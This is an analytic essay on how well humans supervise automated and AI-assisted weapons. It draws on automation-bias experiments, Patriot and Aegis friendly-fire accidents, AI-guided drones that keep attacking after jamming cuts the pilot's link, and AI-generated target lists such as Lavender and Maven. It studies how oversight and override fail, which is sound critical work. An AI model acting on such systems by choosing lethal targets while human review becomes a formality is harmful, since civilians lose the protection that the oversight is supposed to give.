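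There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and they were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. Adjusting for practice scores deals with some of this, but a cadet who takes the task more seriously could still do better in ways that practice scores don't capture.

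### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

The largest test on military personnel used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes.

The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that this difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), features explaining the AI's output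 led people to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

This is good evidence that soldiers will not approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they will catch its mistakes. People who refused AI strikes at random, like the operator who rolled a die, would also approve fewer of them, so the difference in approval between human and AI sources does not show whether participants refused mistaken strikes more often than sound ones. The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is sound.

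Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. People who know that researchers are watching also may not behave as they would during a war. In Gaza, operators reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

### Trainee officers who could see the target

The AI made almost no difference in a study at the Australian Defence Force Academy. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. The trainees watched short films of a person with a rifle, a pistol, a phone or a camera, and used a computer mouse to shoot or hold fire. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of these labels were wrong.

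In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear films, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected the films were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees in September. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The trainees were not especially reliable at identifying objects themselves. One of the objects was an oddly shaped camera. According to the statistical model of the clear films, a trainee had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a man in uniform with a rifle and a wrong label. If the same man carried the camera, the chance was 32%, so most trainees would have shot him. The trainees were nearly as confident in their wrong decisions as in their right ones. They would have been a poor safeguard against a machine that mistook cameras for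 rifles, because they made the same mistake even though they were not deferring to a machine.

With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, particularly in the blurred films, but its result fits with the others. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against, and most of them deferred to it. The cadets had seen enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and they seldom followed it when it was wrong. The Australian trainees could watch the person throughout and mostly ignored the labels. Horowitz and Kahn found a small effect in the same direction within one experiment, where harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points. A plausible explanation is that people defer less when they can see enough to check the machine's advice, but the studies differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right,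 giving operators their own view of the target area does more to prevent deference than reminding them that the machine can be wrong.

### Trust is not the same as behaviour

Several studies have asked soldiers what they think of AI without testing whether they can supervise it. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and used their answers in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) to study trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey described imaginary systems that differed in several features at once, which lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, the features included how the military would use the technology, what it would achieve and what oversight it would have.

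Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, concluded that officers can approve weapons they do not trust, which he considers a serious problem. He was writing about technologies such as the US Air Force's "Loyal Wingman" drone. Distrust might lead an officer to watch such a drone more closely or to override it when it is right, and her survey answers cannot show which she would do. So even if requiring human oversight made officers more comfortable with armed drones, that would not show that the oversight worked.

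People's statements about their own independence are also unreliable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. Holbrook's participants took their task seriously too, yet most changed their minds in response to a robot's random advice.

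### Which remedies have worked

Armed forces mention training more than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Michael Horowitz, one of the study's authors, told Defense One (2026) that this suggests such training "could be effective". But the study did not assign some cadets to training and others to none, so selection, motivation or skill at the task could explain the difference. If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, as the nine-country results suggest, an afternoon's introduction might increase automation bias in someone who started out sceptical. Long training also has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by the American research centre CSET, found that interface design in Airbus and Boeing cockpits contributes to the bias even among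 highly trained pilots.

Telling people about a machine's reliability has had mixed results. The cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, as armed forces would want them to, but this didn't help them in the experiment because both advisers were wrong equally often. Holbrook's robot warned people that it could make mistakes, and they followed it anyway. A general warning doesn't help an operator decide which recommendations to doubt. A display that showed uncertainty about each target might do better, but none of these experiments on force tested one.

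Explanations have a similar problem. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human's. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that get people to check the output independently reduce automation bias the most. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

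Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a simple way to make them think for themselves. Participants did this in every round of Holbrook and colleagues' study and of both aircraft experiments. Holbrook's participants still abandoned most of the answers that the robot disputed, so deciding first did not prevent deference, though it may have reduced it. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much difference the order made.

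Forced delay has better evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from a task with much lower stakes. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to plan healthy meals with the help of an AI, and made some of them wait for its advice, ask for it or answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying something similar for decisions about killing, with time to deliberate before the advice appears. This could work for a planned strike on a building, but the warship's operator has only 14 seconds to stop a shot at a friendly jet, which is too short to add a delay.

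Cummings and Guerlain's solution was to remove the recommendation and let the controller work from the data. The controller then has no recommendation to defer to and probably keeps a more current understanding of the situation. This is slower, and for a salvo of up to 128 missiles the designers still left the routine sorting to the computer.

### What the experiments leave out

The obvious weakness of these experiments is their low stakes. The cadets earned at most 0.1% of their course marks for taking part, Holbrook's online volunteers earned $4.50, and no lives depended on their decisions. Real danger might make an operator more careful, or fear and exhaustion might make her rely more on the machine, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. Students and online volunteers also lack an operator's training, although the Israeli, Australian and West Point studies partly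 address that objection.

The frequency of errors may matter more. In the aircraft experiments and Holbrook's, the advice was no better than chance, and no armed force would knowingly field a machine that inaccurate. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become less watchful as a machine becomes more reliable, so an experiment with frequent errors could make supervisors look more alert than they would be with a reliable weapon. The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, well within the first half hour of Mackworth's watch, before most of the decline he measured.

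Most importantly, participants in the recent experiments were presented with a decision and had to answer. But an operator supervising a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it has to realise, without a prompt, that there is something to decide. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission, so their encouraging result about cadets does not cover an operator who fails to notice the bus because nothing drew her attention to it. Mackworth's clock experiment is closer to supervising such a weapon than anything in the newer studies, but its participants did not have to judge a machine's decisions.

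Kahn and colleagues note that senior officers would be at fault if standing procedures required soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. War on the Rocks (2026) describes another failure that no test of individual judgment would reveal. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. But if the software has filtered out the alternatives and shows only its "best" target, the commander has nothing to compare it with, and could approve the wrong strike even if she is alert, well trained and sceptical.

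## What air defence systems show about supervised automatic fire

For more than 40 years, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves. They have faced long watches, real danger and machines that are usually right, conditions that the laboratory studies lacked. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, which generally have both a manual and an automatic mode.

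### How machine and crew divide the work

In all these systems, a radar detects an object, and a computer works out its course and speed and compares them with stored descriptions of threats. Many systems also send a radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. This challenge can't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet with a broken transmitter, because neither answers.

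Patriot is the US Army's main air defence weapon, and 18 countries operate it. A battery usually has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, an entry in the missile database of CSIS, an American think tank. Two operators in the control station watch a screen on which the software marks each object with a symbol, such as one for an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

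John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the automatic mode was wrong for most of what Patriot does. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely. Its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the software engages. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not handle the details of ballistic missile defence fast enough.

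Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships, combines radar, computers and missiles and can track more than 100 objects at once. In 1988 it could display an aircraft's altitude but not determine its type, so the crew had to judge what it was. Aegis can also operate automatically in some circumstances.

The Phalanx gun leaves its operator the least to do. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once a sailor has switched the gun to automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Yet Lord Astor, the British defence minister, said in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Both statements can be true if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorisation, but in that case the sailor authorises firing before any target has appeared.

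### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began descending towards its base. The aircraft's flight profile matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the screen showed the symbol for one heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the ten seconds often quoted as the time Patriot crews had to veto an engagement in 2003. They fired, as their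 rules for self-defence allowed.

The battery's crew had very little information to make them doubt the symbol. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq.

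Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. Waiting would also have put the crew's lives at risk if the missile had been real.

According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so there was no automatic decision to override. They had the time and authority to hold fire but, like Kakko's person in a box, they had hardly any grounds for doing so.

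### An order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the software could select a target without being able to shoot at it. On 2 April this arrangement failed:

1. Radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile.
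2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted to prepare for an attack, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot.
4. The first available launcher fired automatically.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

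The standby setting was a kind of override, since nothing could fire until a person lifted it. It failed because the person who lifted it did not realise that the system would then fire.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, but only if someone suspected that the missile on the screen did not exist. Hawley does not say how many seconds they had, but notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a crew to get permission from the Air Force. An Army board found that there was enough evidence to abort after the launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

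### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile.

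When many friendly aircraft are flying, even very rare errors can make up a large share of a weapon's engagements. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of its engagements.

Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The Board concluded that this approach was designed for heavy missile attacks and was badly suited to this war. It also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and Patriot's weak exchange of information with other air defence systems. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

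Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are very poor at supervising automatic systems. He describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", even if the crew can formally intervene. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how crews could stay alert through almost a whole day of boredom for the "one minute of panic" at the end. Mackworth found the same problem with his clock, but Vane's crews also had to make a life-or-death decision at the end of the watch.

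The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

The Air Force had reacted more drastically in 2003 by barring Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and the troops who relied on it for protection were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

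### Correct data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire himself, because his crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew radioed warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on those channels, and they took his silence as a sign of hostility. They told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Four minutes after it appeared on radar, he decided to fire. American captains were also under pressure not to wait too long. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had held fire against an Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles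 had killed 37 of his crew.

Aegis's confusing track numbering may have contributed to the mistake. The system first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, so someone who looked up 4474 for him could have read the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

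The frigate USS Sides had no Aegis system, but its crew analysed the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

Pentagon investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed and named combat stress as a likely factor. The Navy then spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays. *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy weapons and develop their software.

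An alert telling Rogers that Flight 655 was climbing might have helped prevent the shootdown, but a rule that only a person may decide to fire would not have.

### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In a similar accident in December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their carrier. The first crew ejected just before a missile hit their jet. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the findings of the Navy's 152-page investigation report.

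Iran-backed Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and the carrier group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracking data, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also faulty, and operators who had just come on shift did not know this, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship then identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

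The investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. A Navy summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* also mentions a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the crew did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

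Attempts to stop the attack also failed. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the attack for almost five minutes. That was ample time for an override, but nobody acted on the warning. A prompt order might have come too late for the first two jets, but the ship had also targeted a third, although it did not fire at it.

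### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence have gradually made human control "meaningless". They catalogued 28 systems operated by at least 60 states, studied how software upgrades had changed the operator's work, and examined accidents in detail. They found that operators had moved from controlling weapons to supervising them. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, and on the earlier warship's timetable an operator would still be identifying the object at that point.

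Bode and Watts also claim that states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without ever openly agreeing to it. They argue that this unspoken norm could undermine the Geneva talks, because governments might promise meaningful human control and then cite existing practice as proof that they already have it. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets, know the situation, and can question the weapon's choices as well as abort.

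Their accident cases support part of this argument. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people, after mistaking it for a cruise missile. According to Iranian officials, the operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher operating apart from its usual radar and command vehicles shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298. Both crews lacked information about the surrounding airspace that might have shown them the target was an airliner.

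The cases are weaker evidence that automation has taken decisions away from people. Of the five shootdowns that Bode and Watts analyse, only the F/A-18 clearly involved automatic fire. People decided to fire on the Tornado and Flight 655, and Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably using manual mode. How much control the Buk crew had is uncertain. Bode and Watts could reply that automation influences a decision even when a person presses the button, as it did in the Tornado case, where the crew that fired relied on the software's symbol.

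Bode and Watts make a good case that supervision is often weak, but a less convincing one that states have steadily lowered their standards. Their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they acknowledge that a weapon's automatic features do not show how armed forces use it, because the rules of engagement are often secret. States have also sometimes increased human control. The American restrictions on Patriot after 2003 gave people more say over each launch, but made the defence less effective.

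### Safe settings and missing numbers

Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept certain automatic defences. In a 2020 publication that Bode and Watts quote, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It noted that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Hawley also supports a high degree of automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot.

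The limits probably matter more than the override in these cases. A person with a few seconds can rarely judge whether an object is a missile, but few airliners or friendly jets fly straight at a warship at a missile's speed. Patriot's automatic mode was much less suitable for airspace full of returning aircraft. Short-range weapons can still be dangerous in some settings. In February 1991, a Phalanx operating in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the Missouri.

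Accident reports cannot show how often automatic defences make mistakes. Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody investigates a weapon that works for years without incident. The number of Patriot engagements in 2003 is known, but it is too small to give a reliable error rate. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes would run from about 2% to 52%. Even a weapon that had engaged 100 targets without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

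The error rate also depends on the denominator. The share of engagements that were mistakes helps a commander judge how far to trust a decision to fire, while the number of mistakes per sortie helps a pilot judge the danger of flying past a battery. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the rate per observation would be smaller still.

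The most important missing number for the override test is how many wrong attacks crews stopped. If Patriot crews faced only the two mistakes in 2003, they stopped none. If they faced 20 and stopped 18, their override worked 90% of the time, but the public record of shootdowns would be the same. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but these don't provide a count. Armed forces could try to count the attacks their crews stopped from their own engagement records, and Bode and Watts call on states to open their practices to this kind of scrutiny.

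## What recent wars show about drones and machine-made target lists

An air defence crew can normally send its weapon a command, even if there is very little time. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine often cannot, because jamming cuts the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. Intelligence officers who approve targets from a computer-generated list can refuse any target, but they may know almost nothing about it. Much of the evidence on these drones and target lists comes from interested parties or anonymous sources.

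### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from an onboard camera. The video and steering commands usually travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much more ground. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

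Ukrainian operators told CSIS that the success rate for most missions with cheap FPV drones is only 10% to 15%. Software that flies the final approach reportedly raises the rate to between 70% and 80%. At 15%, an army needs almost seven drones on average for one hit (1 ÷ 0.15), and at 75% it needs fewer than two. These figures come from people who use or sell the drones, not from controlled tests, but they explain the demand for the software.

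To use this software, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the video still works. The software records what the target looks like, finds it in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can carry on when the signal fails. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

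The jamming that makes this software useful also cuts the pilot's video and command links, so she can no longer watch the target area or call off the attack.

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second. A jammer with a radius of 300 metres would cut off the pilot for the last 12 seconds of flight. The warship's operator needed 13 seconds for an override, so the drone pilot might not have been able to save a bus in that time even with a perfect link. But the maker of a Ukrainian guidance kit called ZIR says its software locks on to targets from one kilometre away and can work by itself over distances of up to three. If jamming cut off the pilot over those distances, she would lose between 40 seconds and two minutes in which she could otherwise have seen the bus and stopped the drone. She also can't know in advance when her last chance to abort will be, because that depends on where the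 enemy has put the jammer.

Designers could make a drone abandon its attack whenever it lost contact with its pilot. The pilot could then veto the attack until the end, but anyone with a jammer could also stop it, which is the problem the software was meant to solve. A fibre-optic cable between the pilot and the drone is a better solution, since jammers do not affect it and the pilot keeps the video and the ability to abort. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that autonomous guidance may be cheaper than cable. An army that has both and chooses autonomous guidance may therefore be giving up control partly to save money, which matters if the law requires it to choose its weapons carefully.

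### What exactly the pilot has chosen

Pavlov and Hunder report that Ukraine has installed these systems in thousands of drones and says a human must make any decision to strike. This is true in the simplest case, where the pilot selects a particular tank and the software only follows it.

Mex's system also uses software trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he places his marker some way from a car, the drone adjusts its course towards the car. This makes up for poor aim, but the software has to infer which object he meant, and it could steer the drone towards the wrong vehicle if two are close together.

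Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda quotes someone who praises a system because its AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who approves that square is in much the same position as Kakko's person in a box, at least until the drone gets closer. ZIR's software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. Soldiers may travel in a civilian car, but recognising the car does not show who is inside.

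### Which loitering munitions people can call off

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. According to manufacturers or other public sources, most have an abort function and at least eight have software that recognises targets. Most are also advertised as needing an operator's approval for each target. Like their catalogue of air defence systems, this one relies on public material, and Bode and Watts could not verify the claims.

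An advertised abort function may also do less than a buyer expects. Bode and Watts describe it as a way to stop a strike if conditions change between the detection of a target and the authorisation of the strike. That period may not include the dive, and the operator cannot abort without a working link. The catalogue shows that manufacturers think customers want an abort function, but not how often one works under jamming.

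Some radar-seeking munitions can abort an attack without an operator. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) cites media reports that the Taiwanese Chien Hsiang, a near-copy of the Israeli Harpy, can break off its attack and return to circling when the radar stops transmitting. This mechanism responds only to whether the radar is transmitting, so the munition would still strike a working radar with a school bus parked beside it.

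An official inquiry may establish little about how an autonomous weapon was used, as happened with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters with weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, which they had programmed to attack without a data link. The panel gave the matter one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages and did not state explicitly whether the Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode or had killed anyone.

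The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. After the panel's report, STM said that operators fully controlled every strike and that the drone was autonomous only in navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its description of the weapon rather than the weapon itself. A manufacturer's claims about autonomy are therefore weak evidence, since a company may exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics.

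### A drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

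Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators gave several reasons to think the drone had no pilot. The drones used in these attacks carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the article, about six drones had flown together and none was transmitting. Investigators also found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents included terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to attack.

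Nearly all this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that these contained its minicomputer. That is independent evidence of the hardware but not of what the software did. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that their deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

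If the account is right, nobody could watch or stop the drone after launch. But an override might not have saved the victims. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, so the people who launched this one had apparently chosen a civilian target. A pilot with the same orders would have had little reason to call off the attack, since being able to watch and override a weapon protects civilians only if the person in control is trying to protect them.

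Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, acknowledged such tests, and Meduza says that no deaths from them have been reported. However, according to Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones may have killed soldiers during a test about two years earlier. His claim fits poorly with CSIS's conclusion in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, although a single test could have gone unnoticed.

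Kramer also reports an argument for requiring AI in weapons, similar to Devitt's point about a projectile that could detect a child and abort by itself. Such a requirement could protect civilians if the software were trained to avoid people. A Ukrainian drone expert described the Zaporizhzhia drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects, which is a much narrower ability than avoiding people.

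### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to the copy in the AI Incident Database. They were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

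Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many of certain characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list at one point had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. Early in the war, the army still gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

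By the reported figures, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking that each target was male would remove any women from that group but none of the men.

An officer who approves a name also learns little about where the bomb will land. Common Dreams reported that the army bombed the homes of people on the list after these brief checks. A family could come home between the approval and the strike, and somebody would have to be watching the house to notice.

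A Patriot crew has little time because a missile is approaching, but in Gaza the time pressure seems to have come at least partly from the number of targets. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had written that a target-generating machine would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and someone with that view would see a 20-second check as an improvement.

The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The military was describing its rules, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or if the army counted a 20-second look as an examination.

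Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. It argues that collecting data about a person differs from analysing it, so the important question is whether an analyst re-examines a proposed target before it goes to the strike team. An analyst who went back to the original intelligence could find mistakes that an officer looking only at Lavender's output would miss.

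The officers' accounts deserve some weight because they were criticising their own army. But six accounts are too few to show how typical a 20-second check was. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours it struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources and helps plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

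Officials have confirmed using AI but have given few details. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools help "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and that humans always make the final decision on whether to attack, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that senior officials said Maven identifies the most important targets and helps choose weapons.

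Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post, says that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to suggest targets, provide their coordinates and rank them by importance. But in March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* still described the military's exact use of Maven as unclear.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each approval could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets long before the war. If 100 officers each worked for 12 hours, dividing the targets among them, they could spend 72 minutes on each one. Ten officers would have about seven minutes. Cooper's statement establishes who made the final decisions, but not how long those people took or how much they knew.

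On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. This is fairly strong evidence because the officials were describing an inquiry into their own side. An opinion piece in Rudaw, also citing the Times, blames outdated targeting data within Maven. That claim is second-hand, and outdated data can also mislead planners who don't use AI.

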